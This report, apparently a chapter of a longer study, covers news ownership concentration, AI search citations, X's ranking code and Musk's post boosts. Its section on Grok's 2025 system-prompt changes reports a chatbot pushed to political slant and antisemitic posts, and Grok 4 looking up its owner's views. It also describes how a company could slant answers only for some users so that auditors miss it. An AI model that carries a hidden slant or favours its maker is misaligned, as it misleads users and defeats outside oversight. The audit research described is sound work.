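Concentration seems to affect newsrooms. In surveys from 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where ownership was more concentrated (a correlation of 0.32), and the link remained after Carragher controlled for national income, internet access and population. Carragher found much less evidence of an effect on audiences. People in more concentrated markets read more news from outlets of low or mixed credibility, but differences in national income could explain this, and concentration had no clear link with trust in the news.

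Carragher took AI citation counts from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs records which sites five AI systems cite when they answer questions from Google's "People also ask" lists. The table shows the HHI of each system's citations divided by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets, as a median across countries. A figure above 1 means the system's citations are more concentrated than people's visits.

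| System | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The outlet that the systems cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. Traffic also explains only part of the similarity between the systems. Their shared link with traffic would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.26 between two systems' rankings, but the actual correlation was 0.65. Someone buying influence over AI answers would therefore look for different outlets from someone seeking readers, and an outlet that did well with one system would probably do well with the others.

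The ratios tend to be higher in countries where ownership is more dispersed. If readers came to follow AI citations, the most varied news markets would change the most.

### State media in native-language answers

In the Ahrefs data, which come mainly from questions in English, AI systems did not favour state-controlled outlets. Carragher also analysed Search Arena, a set of questions that real users asked AI search systems, about 40 per cent of them in other languages. When people asked in their country's language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic.

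State outlets received 1.01 times the citations that their traffic would predict, almost exactly their share, while the comparable commercial outlets received 0.61 times theirs. State media did well only in comparison with the commercial outlets, because the AI systems tend to cite large outlets less than their traffic would predict, and this largely didn't happen to state outlets.

However, state-controlled media received 16.7 per cent of the citations of the same group of outlets when the question was in the local language, compared with 6.0 per cent when it was in English. Russia and China account for most of the gap. Questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin drew 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. The numbers for other countries are too small to rely on. Romania's state outlets appear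 to have received 26 times their expected share, but that figure is based on four citations, and Hungary's received none out of 55.

This evidence is about states that dominate the supply of news in their own language. It fits the data-void account of how propaganda gets into chatbots' answers. A private owner would find it hard to do the same in English, where competition is much greater.

### AI Overviews beside the Paramount merger

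Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results and link to a few sources. Carragher estimated what would happen if all unpaid search traffic passed through them and readers went to news outlets in proportion to how often the summaries cited them. Concentration by owner would rise by 33.3 per cent in the United States and by 26.3 per cent in the median country.

For comparison, Carragher calculated the effect of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which twelve state attorneys general and the Writers Guild of America had challenged. Combining the two companies' outlets raises American concentration by 9.9 per cent, less than a third as much. Kennedy and Prat's older survey implies a similar increase. In 2017, CNN's owner had 5 per cent of American attention and CBS had just under 4 per cent, a share calculated from its published power of 0.04.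 Merging them would have added about 39 points to an attention HHI of 317, an increase of 12 per cent.

Both percentages are increases from a low base. Matter and Widmer put the American HHI at about 300 when they group sites by direct owner. The merger would raise it to about 330 and the AI scenario to 400, both well below 1,500, where moderate concentration starts.

The merger gives one company control of two newsrooms, while the AI scenario moves readers towards the outlets that Google cites most without giving anyone another newsroom. The index leaves out Google, which chooses those outlets. The comparison therefore shows that AI search could redistribute readers more than a big merger does, but not which of the two gives somebody more power to slant the news.

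The scenario assumes that traffic follows citations, and nobody has shown that it does. Carragher cites an estimate that people click about one in twenty AI citation links, a far lower rate than in ordinary search. Many readers would probably stay on Google's page, and news sites would lose traffic overall. Carragher expects that loss to increase concentration indirectly, because a news organisation's costs are mostly fixed and large groups can spread them over more readers. Testing this would take several years of data on both traffic and citations.

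Part of the measured concentration may arise because each answer links to only a few sources. If every answer had room for three links, an outlet that ranked fourth on every question would never be cited, even if a tenth of the public read it. Carragher acknowledges that some of the gap between citations and traffic may be unavoidable for this reason.

The Ahrefs questions also lean heavily towards English and the United States. English-language outlets get 40 per cent of the traffic in the data but 62 per cent of the citations. This skew is probably not the main cause of the result, because the owner-level figure is 1.38 both for all outlets and for English-language outlets alone. A more serious weakness is that only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites have a known owner. Carragher suggests treating the AI findings as hypotheses for later work to test.

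### Why another study finds less concentration

Matter and Widmer studied ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania and Switzerland. They looked up who had registered each news site's web address, found that organisation in a large company database, and traced its chain of owners until it ended or the stakes fell to 1 per cent or less. They then calculated the HHI for sites, direct owners and ultimate owners. The table shows the three countries where the HHI was above the low band at any of these levels, with the United States for comparison. Their figures, originally on a scale from 0 to 1, are converted here to the 10,000-point scale.

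| Country | Sites | Direct owners | Ultimate owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2,600 | 3,500 | 1,600 |
| United Kingdom | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Switzerland | 1,100 | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| United States | 200 | 300 | 300 |

They conclude that concentration is mostly low to moderate, and that a few ultimate owners don't dominate these markets. Their findings are closer to Carragher's than they seem. Carragher's median of 1,715 is also moderate by the 2010 thresholds, and the two studies' figures for the United Kingdom are 1,877 and about 2,000.

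The choice of countries explains part of the remaining difference. Matter and Widmer cover ten Western democracies, most of them large, while Carragher's 42 countries include many smaller markets that can support fewer news organisations.

The studies also treat small outlets differently. Carragher leaves out sites without an ownership record, which tend to be small, so the remaining owners' shares look larger than they are. The records cover 70 per cent of news traffic but only 29 per cent of sites, and countries with poorer coverage do appear more concentrated. Matter and Widmer have ownership data for at least 83 per cent of traffic in every country, and count only sites where at least a quarter of the stories concern politics. Their traffic figures date from 2018 to 2020, before AI summaries appeared in search results.

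The HHI depends most on the level at which ownership is measured. Suppose four investment funds own equal shares of a company with 40 per cent of a country's news traffic. The company adds 1,600 to the HHI if it is counted as one owner, but only 400 if its traffic is divided among the four funds, although the same management still runs the newsroom. Dividing traffic this way lowers Poland's index from 3,500 to 1,600. Carragher groups sites by media company and treats all of a country's state-controlled outlets as one owner, which is closer to Matter and Widmer's middle column.

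Direct ownership is probably a better guide than ultimate ownership to who can slant the news. Shareholdings can also obscure who controls a company. A family trust elects 70 per cent of the New York Times Company's board through a special class of shares, but the database mostly records the ordinary shares that outside investors hold. Its ultimate-owner figures therefore attribute the newspaper to many investors who have little say in running it.

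Matter and Widmer find that 57 per cent of outlets have a single ultimate owner, but those outlets get only 45 per cent of the traffic, because larger outlets tend to have many shareholders. Financial firms are the largest or second-largest group of ultimate owners in every country they studied except Switzerland, though many of these firms may hold the shares purely as an investment.

### Whether outlets with one owner report the same news

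Concentrated ownership matters less if owners leave their editors alone. Matter and Widmer tested this by comparing which events pairs of outlets covered. Their measure is twice the number of events both outlets covered, divided by the sum of the two outlets' event counts. If one outlet reports events A, B and C and another reports A and D, the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.4. Pairs with the same direct owner scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.04 for pairs with different owners. Being in the same country doesn't explain the gap, since pairs from the same country with different owners scored only 0.055.

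Matter and Widmer checked whether owners buy outlets that already resemble each other by looking at pairs that were under one owner in either 2020 or 2023 but not both. The same pair's similarity score was 0.33 higher when it had a common owner than when it did not. Pairs that later came under one owner had not been growing more alike beforehand.

This is good evidence that ownership changes coverage, but the average depends heavily on a few large deals. The reorganisation of one group of 102 American local outlets accounts for 43 per cent of the pairs that changed status. Without that reorganisation, the difference drops to 0.18. When each deal counts equally, it drops to 0.06, so a typical purchase changes coverage much less than the average suggests.

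Similar coverage also doesn't prove that owners impose their politics, because a company with twenty local sites can save money by running one story on all of them. The similarity was large for both political events (0.33) and other events (0.26), which fits shared copy better than political instructions. Having the same owner was associated with about twice as much similarity in tone on political events as on other events, which is some sign of a political motive. But most of that difference disappeared when Matter and Widmer compared only the events that both outlets had covered. Their measure of tone also records how positive or negative an article sounds, not which party it favours.

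Gentzkow and Shapiro's earlier research on American newspapers found that readers' preferences explained most of the papers' political slant and ownership explained little. Matter and Widmer suggest that copying a story from one site to another has become so cheap that owners now have more effect. They didn't measure what readers believed, so their results show how an owner can change the supply of news, but not whether that changes any votes.

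### What the indices leave out

Both 2026 studies leave out platforms and news aggregators because they are meant to measure who owns news organisations. Carragher reports that removing platforms and other non-news sites cuts the American HHI by about three quarters. Matter and Widmer count someone who follows a link from a social network to a newspaper as the newspaper's reader, but don't count someone who sees only the headline. A platform that decides which links people see, or a company that sets a chatbot's instructions, can therefore have a great deal of influence but a market share of zero in these studies.

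Kennedy and Prat include Facebook, which was among the top three organisations in 14 of the countries they studied. In the United States it reached 52 per cent of people, more than News Corp, but had only 6 per cent of attention because its users followed many other sources. This measure treats Facebook as just another news source, but some users may have found their other sources through it, in which case its real influence was larger.

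The indices also miss influence that doesn't change anyone's share of traffic. Media capture through advertising or licences gives influence without ownership, and a story that one newspaper breaks may reach most of the public through other outlets. The indices don't measure owners' motives either. Prat gives the example of someone who owns both a carmaker and a newspaper, and who may earn more by trading favourable coverage for import tariffs than the newspaper could earn from its readers.

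### Merger review by attention share

Competition authorities normally ask whether a merger would raise prices or leave customers with less choice. A newspaper and a television channel hardly compete on price, so authorities have little reason to object on those grounds if one buys the other. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat supports adding a separate review alongside the usual one, as proposed by a committee on digital platforms at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Officials would examine the danger to democracy if the merged company's attention share passed a set threshold.

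The United Kingdom has already used shares of news attention to review a media merger. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission saw no threat to competition and cleared the deal. British law also allows a review of media plurality, and the Competition and Markets Authority carried one out using a survey of 2,894 people about their news sources. Sky had about 6 per cent of attention and Murdoch's News Corp about 3 per cent, so together they would have ranked third, behind the BBC and the commercial broadcaster ITN. The authority advised the government to allow the purchase only if Fox sold all of Sky News, and Fox never completed the deal.

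American courts have been less receptive to this kind of measure. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, introduced a Diversity Index that gave television, radio, newspapers and the internet fixed weights and split each medium's weight equally among its outlets in a city. The New York Times therefore counted as much as the Staten Island Advance. A federal appeals court accepted the aim but struck down the index for "several irrational assumptions and inconsistencies".

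Attention share corrects that mistake but relies on its own assumptions. Prat acknowledges that his figures treat an hour of television as equal to an hour of reading, and that the survey behind them doesn't record time at all. The legal threshold would also be hard to justify, because nobody has measured well enough what fraction of voters are completely trusting. By the formula, an owner with 10 per cent of attention could overcome a lead of 11 points if all voters were completely trusting, but only 2 points if a fifth of them were.

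The economist David Hémous, commenting on Kennedy and Prat's paper, used two hypothetical countries to illustrate a different problem. In the first, half the population reads the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, while the other half watches Fox News and CNN. In the second, one half follows the Journal and Fox, and the other half follows the Post and CNN. Hémous argued that the second country is much more polarised, although a measure of how many sources people share is the same in both. Attention share is also the same. News Corp, as the owner of the Journal and Fox, has 50 per cent in both countries, but only the second has an audience that gets all its news from News Corp.

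The proposal also does little about the richest buyers. When two news companies merge, their attention shares add up, but when someone who owns no news outlet buys one, its share passes to a new owner and concentration stays the same. Neither Jeff Bezos's purchase of the Washington Post nor Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter would have raised any index described here. Carragher wants competition law to cover AI systems as well, arguing that they can redistribute attention on the scale of a large merger. Reviewing mergers wouldn't be enough for that, because a company can change which outlets its AI system cites without buying anything.

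## What owners of platforms and AI models can change

The owner of a social network or a chatbot can change a setting for every user at once and keep it in place, whereas a campaign that buys adverts pays for each view and loses its audience when the money runs out. Most users keep the default settings. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that 76 per cent of the active American X users they recruited were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

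Suppose 50 million people a day each see 100 posts on a platform, and the owner gives one post in every hundred to a favoured cause. The cause gets 50 million views a day. An outsider would pay $2.5 million a day for that many views at $50 per thousand, the advert price that Chen and colleagues used, or $135,000 at $2.70, the lowest price in Google's data. The owner gives up only whatever else would have filled the space. A post in a feed may be worth less than a video advert, but readers have no reason to suspect that anyone is promoting it.

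The owner of a platform can change the order of posts in a feed and the rules for hiding them. The owner of an AI model can change its training, the standing instructions it gets before each conversation, and the sources it looks up. Some of these changes take minutes and others take months, and some are far easier for outsiders to see than others.

### How X scores a post

X's feed is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code, first in 2023 and again in a large update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished feed and followed each decision backwards through roughly 615,000 lines. When a user opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on, which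 makes 15 probabilities in all. The score is

(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅) × *m*

Each *p* is the probability of a reaction, each *w* is the weight X gives to that reaction, and *m* combines later adjustments. With the code's default values, for instance, a reply from an account the user doesn't follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56 per cent of the original score.

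The platform predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each way, then weights each reaction by how much it values it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes the predictions from the weights and notes that a platform can easily change the weights. Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, and a 2 per cent chance of liking post B and a 3 per cent chance of replying to it. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.06 to B's 0.05. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as in figures published alongside the 2023 code, B ranks higher, with 0.83 to A's 0.32. The heavier weight on replies moves posts that start arguments up the ranking, although nobody has made a decision about politics.

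Bekavac and Mayer couldn't find the current weights. The code lists 30 of them, all set to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs.

The 2023 code also explicitly favoured accounts with a paid blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, though the ranking model still receives an account's verification status and may use it. But even a published multiplier is weak evidence of what users saw. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) examined real feeds from February 2023, the month before the code was first released, and found that accounts with the paid checkmark were no more visible than unverified ones.

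### What the feed did to opinions

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Because participants had started on different feeds, the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

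| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the figures in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes a small but detectable 0.12 standard deviations toward the conservative side. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

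Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal ones and 27 per cent more from political activists, but 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their chronological feeds afterwards. This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Another possible explanation, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed in some unmeasured way from those who had kept the default. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system.

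The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. If the explanation is right, this common remedy is less effective, because people who switch after years on the default feed would still be following the accounts it led them to follow.

None of this shows that Musk chose the result. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. Efstratiou and colleagues found a similar advantage for right-leaning accounts in February 2023, but it disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. An algorithm that promotes agitating posts can favour one side without anyone choosing that side, although the owner's replies and reposts are harder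 to attribute to accident.

Deliberately re-ranking a feed can also change attitudes. Graham describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers reordered X feeds to show people less partisan hostility and fewer antidemocratic posts. Participants' feelings towards their political opponents shifted by more than two points on a scale of 0 to 100, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change. The researchers needed volunteers and a browser extension, but X's owner could make the same adjustment, or its opposite, for every user.

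### Musk's own posts

The clearest case of an owner promoting himself is from February 2023, when Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after his tweet about the Super Bowl did worse than one by President Biden (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024). On 14 February, users started to discuss how often he appeared in their feeds, according to *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024). Musk disputed the reports, though he also posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter".

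Efstratiou and colleagues studied feeds dating from 11 to 27 February from 376 participants, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. The president's official account, which came second in both, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones. The timing fits the reported boost, though popular accounts may appear more often in algorithmic feeds anyway.

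The evidence for 2024 is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures, before and after mid-July.

| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and shows how much higher Musk's figures were than they would have been at everyone else's growth rate.

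The dividing date, 13 July, came from a statistical test for sudden jumps, as Iyer (2024) explains in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*. On that day a gunman shot at Trump and Musk endorsed him. The timing could mean that Musk changed the algorithm to help Trump, but Musk also became a central figure in the campaign that day, and people would have wanted to read him more. Comparing him with other accounts allows for a general rise in interest in politics, but not for a rise in interest in Musk himself, so it can't separate the two explanations. X had also restricted researchers' access to data, and the sample may be missing posts. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the preprint, told Iyer that it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or a quirk of the algorithm.

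The same study found that Republican accounts gained more views than Democratic ones after the jump, but there was no partisan gap in reposts.

Musk now reaches many people on X who don't follow him, whatever the cause. An audit of X feeds, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), found that his account appeared most often, followed by those of the American radio host Alex Jones and two politicians from the far-right AfD, which Musk had endorsed in December. Only a fifth of the posts in the algorithmic feed came from accounts the user followed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 automated accounts during the American campaign and found that the default feed leaned right even for new accounts.

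### Hidden posts, labels and links

An owner also decides who may post and which posts to hide. After Musk bought Twitter, the company readmitted people it had banned for spreading harmful falsehoods. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement rose more for contentious accounts than for ordinary users, but it couldn't separate the effects of the takeover from those of the algorithm.

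The 2025 code lets xAI's model Grok label posts, and filters can then remove those labelled as spam, gore, adult or violent. The code doesn't define these labels, or others such as "slop" and "low quality", because Grok applies them outside the published code. One label records whether a post leans left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, if X turns on the logging, the system can record how many left, right and neutral posts it has shown each user. X could also make the label affect ranking with a fairly small change, which wouldn't have to appear in the published code.

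Some rules have political effects without any apparent political purpose. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) analysed view counts for about 39 million posts on X about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election. It found that, after adjusting for each author's popularity, posts with links to other websites got between an eighth and a quarter of the views of posts without them. The penalty was the same for left and right and for reliable and unreliable sources. The most likely motive is commercial, since people who follow a link leave X. But newspapers mostly post links, so the rule hurts them more than it hurts activists, and it may partly explain why news organisations did so badly in the algorithmic feed.

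The team found no systematic penalty on any viewpoint or community, but it did find unexplained gaps between individual accounts. For example, the median visibility of Trump's posts was about four times that of Kamala Harris's.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

An AI company can shape the opinions a model expresses by choosing the text used to train it and the answers rewarded in later training. This takes months and a great deal of computing, and outsiders can't identify the resulting slant by examining the model's internal numbers. The company can also change the system prompt, a page or so of instructions in ordinary language that it places before every conversation. An employee can rewrite these instructions in minutes.

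Grok is the best-documented example of the power of such instructions and the trouble they cause. In February 2025 it briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had changed the instructions at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It promised to publish the instructions and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

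Musk was meanwhile complaining about Grok in public. In June, after a gunman killed a Democratic politician in Minnesota, Musk wrote that the far left was "murderously violent". Grok's replies to users were that the evidence didn't support this (Fast Company, 2025). Another user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns, according to WBUR (2025).

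In early July xAI told Grok to assume that some of what the media reported was biased. Fortune (2025) quoted an answer from that week in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) found another new instruction in the published text, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update the night before had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

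To measure the overall effect, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey organisation under each of the instructions xAI had used (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). Later changes brought Grok back closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

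A few sentences could shift a chatbot's politics within days, but xAI couldn't control where it ended up. Musk acknowledged this in a 12 July post quoted by Maginative. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, blamed "garbage" in the underlying model, and said he expected the next version to be much better. If he is right, an owner who wants a reliable slant has to build it in during training, where it is harder to see.

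Other biases seem to be unintended. In July 2025 users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, had concluded that as an AI it had no opinions and had searched for its company's instead. A model can apparently come to favour its maker without being instructed to. Users get the same slanted answer whether or not the bias was intended, but a company may want to find and correct a bias it did not intend.

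### Choosing the sources

The maker of a chatbot that searches the web decides which pages it can use. Outsiders can plant pages for the chatbot to find, but the maker can exclude a newspaper altogether. Files taken in September 2026 from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, included a list of blocked sites that the system describes to the agent as a "safety blocklist". Bekavac and Mayer report that the list includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. There may be an innocent reason, such as copyright, but a user who asked Muse about the news would have no way of knowing that these outlets were missing.

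An owner can also create a new source of information. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which Musk presented as a correction to what he considers Wikipedia's left-wing bias. Many of the first articles closely followed Wikipedia's text. If other companies' chatbots start citing Grokipedia, Musk's choices could reach people who have never used any of his products, which he can't do by instructing Grok alone.

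### Slanted assistants and their audience

Experiments suggest that a hidden slant can change what people think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text for one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had about 300 Democrats and Republicans talk to a model that was liberal, conservative or neutral. People moved towards the model's slant when giving their views on unfamiliar issues or dividing up a city's budget, even if it went against their own party.

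These participants had come to get something done, whereas those in the persuasion experiments described earlier had come to hear an argument. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. In these conversations too, users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and rarely stated an opinion. A person who asks for a summary of a ballot measure may be less on guard than one who is having an argument, though neither experiment tested that.

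The audience is large but hard to measure. Zu cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If 3.9 per cent of those messages were political, there would be about 700 million political messages a week, roughly a thousand times the earlier estimate of 650,000 political questions. Zu's definition is much broader, since it covers the whole world and includes messages such as a complaint to a government office. The 3.9 per cent is also a share of conversations, not messages, and it comes from people who agreed to make their conversations public and may not be typical.

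Fewer people rely on chatbots than on social media for news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that 7 per cent of people across the countries it surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, as did 15 per cent of those under 25. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 9 per cent of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. These figures have probably risen since. ChatGPT was the most widely used for news, followed by Google's and Meta's assistants. xAI, the company with the best-documented political interventions, therefore does not have the most readers, although its chatbot Grok also answers questions inside X, where many people see the replies.

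### Whether anyone would notice

Users can leave a platform whose owner they distrust. Iyer reported that more than 700,000 people joined Bluesky, a rival to X, in the weeks around the 2024 election. But Musk had over 200 million followers on X, and people who leave lose their contacts there. Those who leave are probably the users who disagree with the owner most, so he loses the people he would most need to persuade. Changing chatbots is easier because users have no followers to leave behind, and anyone dissatisfied with all the companies can run an open model.

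Employees are another check on owners, because a change that takes many people is hard to keep secret. The press quickly learned about the 2023 boost, which took 80 engineers. Adding a new weight or a sentence in a system prompt takes far fewer people, so it is easier to keep secret.

The known cases came to light because they were crude. Grok brought up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and Musk's posts filled the feeds of people who didn't follow him. A careful owner would aim for a smaller change, and whether outsiders could detect it would depend partly on how many answers they checked. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers on disputed questions favour the left and half the right. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a shift of ten percentage points takes about 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after it. Detecting a shift of two points takes about 10,000 from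 each period, which is a lot for a journalist but manageable for a well-equipped research team.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) have shown that this kind of monitoring works. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They found gradual drifts and some abrupt shifts, often mild but consistent across many questions. Some coincided with an announced update, while others had no known explanation. So outsiders can detect a subtle change, but they can't tell from the answers whether the company meant to alter the model's politics, was correcting an error or had changed something unrelated.

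A company could also slant a model's answers for only some users. The models in that study answered differently when the question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". A company that wanted to influence only undecided voters could leave everyone else's answers unchanged, and an auditor who gave no personal details would see nothing wrong. Feeds are even harder to monitor because each one is personal. Gauthier and colleagues had to pay people to install software that copied their posts, and only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey installed it.

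A slant small enough to go unnoticed will also change fewer minds. It may still be worthwhile to the owner, since it costs little and can influence every user for years. But no experiment has run long enough to show whether such small effects accumulate or fade.

### Published instructions and outside audits

Publishing a model's instructions is an easy remedy, and it helped in July 2025. xAI had started publishing its instructions in May, so reporters could point to the line about politically incorrect claims within days. Anthropic also publishes the instructions for its Claude chatbot. But publication didn't stop xAI from adding the line, and xAI attributed the antisemitic posts to an update elsewhere in the system that had brought back instructions it no longer meant to use. Readers can't tell from a published file whether the model is running the same text or how it was trained.

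Published code has similar limits. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's working system relies on something the company left out of the release, including the ranking model, the weights, and Grok's instructions for labelling posts. The release also contains code that no longer runs, which could easily lead an auditor to accuse X of something it has stopped doing. They recommend that platforms publish the values actually in use, document how well each AI label performs, mark which code is live, and update the release whenever the system changes. An auditor with access to the model could answer some questions with a simple test, such as scoring the same posts with and without a paid checkmark to see whether it still increases reach.

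The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data that platforms don't make public. It doesn't mention source code, but doesn't rule it out either. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. Platforms object that full disclosure would expose trade secrets and help spammers evade filters. That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against giving approved researchers controlled access.

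## Money and AI-made adverts in the 2026 United States midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 provided real-world evidence on two parts of the argument. Campaigns bought airtime for AI-made adverts on a large scale for the first time, and executives, investors and companies in the AI industry spent more than $100 million to influence who won seats in Congress. The adverts are evidence about parties, candidates and their supporters, while the spending is evidence about rich individuals and firms. AI-made adverts and AI industry money need not overlap, since a candidate who uses AI to imitate his opponent's voice may have no ties to an AI company, and an AI company's political committee can buy adverts made without AI.

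### What the advert counts measure

The best-known count of AI-made adverts comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), they searched for adverts with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports about AI-made adverts, and looked for artificial images in the television, streaming and online adverts they were already tracking. They then added up AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors had spent on each advert.

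The Wesleyan Media Project published its first total in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports the October count, which covers 34 states. The latest figures come from UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* and NHPR.

| Count | Adverts | Spending | Republican share of spending | Adverts with an AI label |
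|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | – | – |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 88% | 27% |
| Latest | nearly 300 | over $187 million | over 90% | – |

The same group found less than $50,000 of such spending for the whole 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

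Most of this money paid for showing the adverts. October's total averages about $620,000 an advert, three times what Fred Davis says even an elaborate AI scene costs to generate. The totals also include all spending on adverts in which AI supplied only part of the content, such as a stock shot of a handshake. Even counted this way, $187 million is about 1.6 per cent of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact projected for all political adverts in the cycle.

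The researchers say they are certainly missing some adverts, in 2024 as well as 2026. In May 2026 they called the count a new line of analysis, so they may have searched the 2024 adverts less thoroughly. Some of the growth within 2026 may also come from better searching. But only an enormous number of missed adverts in 2024 could explain a rise from $50,000 to $187 million, so most of the increase is probably real.

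A search that relies on disclaimers and news reports finds labelled and scandalous adverts most easily, so the true share of AI-made adverts with a label is probably below 27 per cent. The search method could also explain part of the gap between the parties, since a fabricated speech by an opponent is more likely to make the news than an AI-generated sunset. However, in a trade survey that Greenwood cites, Republican consultants reported more daily use of AI than Democratic ones.

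Both parties face the same prices, so cost doesn't explain why Republicans used AI so much more. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for AI makes their voters more tolerant of AI-made adverts. If he is right, a campaign's willingness to use AI depends partly on its supporters' tolerance, which a large budget doesn't increase.

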